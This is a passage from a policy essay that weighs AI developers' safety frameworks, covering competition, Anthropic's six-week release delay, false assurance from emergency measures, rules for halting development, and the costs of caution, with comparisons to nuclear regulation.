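The collective-action argument is therefore strong against measures that would lose a developer much of its market, and weak against ones that take little effort, such as preparing to notify the authorities of a theft. It is also easy to abuse, because every developer can claim to be more responsible than its rivals, and if they all do, none of them slows down. Anthropic admits in its policy that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

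One company's restraint can also influence the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract recruits and competitors copy those practices to keep up (Amodei, 2026). The spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one fits this account. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company that races to stay in front also encourages others to race, and that even Anthropic's standards are inadequate.

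Anthropic's conduct since February has been mixed. In June it said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Amodei asked for government powers to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This partly meets what Williams and Freund had asked for. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the company's October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

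Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that a month later Anthropic postponed a model's release and limited its use by staff while it improved its safeguards. The delay shows that a leading developer can exercise some restraint without an agreement, although six weeks is much shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind.

Competition limits the argument's conclusion, though it doesn't refute any of the four premises. Expensive requirements need a regulator that can impose them on every leading developer.

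### False assurance and the case for stopping

A developer with good emergency measures may take risks it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its developer refuses to release anything above 3%. Emergency measures then cut the chance to 2%, so the developer releases the model. The measures work as intended, but the risk from this model has risen from zero to 2%.

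Hatz describes a 2022 model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the total risk across an industry, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Emergency measures can also become an excuse for a weak design basis, as the IAEA warned nuclear operators. In the United States, operators can now count FLEX equipment in some of the risk calculations they use to justify other changes at a plant.

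A framework could reduce this danger by not letting the developer count the emergency measures when it decides whether to go ahead. In the example, the developer would still have to treat the risk as 4%, so it would withhold the model. The measures would then only add protection to models that were acceptable without them. Nuclear designers follow a similar rule when they show that a plant can survive a design-basis accident with its safety-grade equipment alone.

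Some critics object that even this treats the decision to build as settled. According to the engineer whose review MIRI published, companies in mature industries don't start an operation unless they can guarantee its safety to the required level of confidence. The engineer's main example is Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, who decided he would leave the project if the chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. In a 2023 survey, AI experts gave a median estimate of 5% to 10% for human extinction from AI, more than 10,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer acknowledges that the survey figure covers a whole field rather than one project in one year, but adjusting for this is unlikely to close so large a gap.

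The literature that Hatz reviews includes a milder version of the same principle. Under "affirmative safety", which Wasil and colleagues take from nuclear regulation, a developer must show that certain risks are below a limit set in advance. This puts the burden of proof on the developer without assuming that it is impossible to meet.

A safety policy can also reassure the public more than it should. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (November 2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed a statement criticising the gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its attempt to build AI that improves itself. In the discussion of Karnofsky's essay, one critic estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding had gone into evaluations and conditional commitments instead of efforts to slow development directly, though others thought this was overstated.

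*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* replies that voluntary policies aren't enough but would make effective regulation easier. That prediction was partly right. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But these laws are mainly about disclosure and risk management, and do not impose the general slowdown that the critics wanted.

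The case for stopping is strongest for systems that people couldn't detect or control, where the fourth premise fails. But a halt needs a rule for when to end it. Otherwise it may end because the developer runs short of money or a competitor catches up. OpenAI's framework has no such rule for its Critical level. The MIRI engineer would wait until humanity has the expertise to build superintelligence safely, perhaps through a science that predicts how an artificial mind will behave. Nobody has yet specified a test that would show humanity has that expertise.

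Anthropic's six-week delay had a date and a purpose, but the company can extend it if it isn't "satisfied" with its progress by January, and outsiders can't check whether it is satisfied. A better rule would specify the test, the pass mark, who judges the result, and what happens if the safeguards never pass.

A halt doesn't remove the need for other protections. Thieves can still steal existing models, and people who already have the weights can keep using them. Even someone who wants all frontier training to stop tomorrow has reason to want developers to report thefts and governments to prepare for pandemics. The danger that emergency measures create false assurance doesn't refute the argument's premises, but it means those measures should never replace a rule for when to stop.

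### The cost of caution

Heavy safety requirements can delay AI's benefits as well as its harms. Amodei expects AI to bring great advances in medicine, science and poverty reduction, which is one of his reasons for opposing a general pause. Karnofsky wants policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain". He fears that overly demanding policies will lead safety staff to spend their time on compliance, engineers to satisfy the wording of a rule but not its purpose, and people to turn against safety work in general.

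He gives an example from his own company, Anthropic. He thinks its limits on how fast data can leave its servers were a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on protecting the weights drew attention away from many small, unglamorous security improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats.

People who make this objection often cite nuclear power. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels, so rules that slowed its growth probably led to more deaths. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its reactors and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the resulting drop in heating use caused more deaths than the accident itself.

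Safety rules only partly explain why nuclear power became expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that the cost of American containment buildings had more than doubled since 1976, and that regulation explained only some of the increase. Requirements for events beyond the design basis have also added little to the total cost. The American industry spent roughly $40 million per reactor after Fukushima, whereas the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion to build. The deaths in Japan resulted from shutting reactors down, not from requirements to buy equipment such as portable pumps.

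The same distinction matters for AI. Suppose that a new model would bring benefits worth $100 billion a year, and that a delay loses only the benefits for that time. A six-week delay then costs about $11.5 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $16 trillion, the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.07 percentage points. A three-year halt would cost $300 billion and would have to lower the chance by nearly 2 percentage points.

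The burden of these requirements is therefore a serious objection to a long halt if the risk is small, but a much weaker objection to short delays and permanent emergency measures. It does not show that any of the argument's premises are false. If competitors offer a similar model in the meantime, users lose less from the delay, but the delay also prevents less of the risk.
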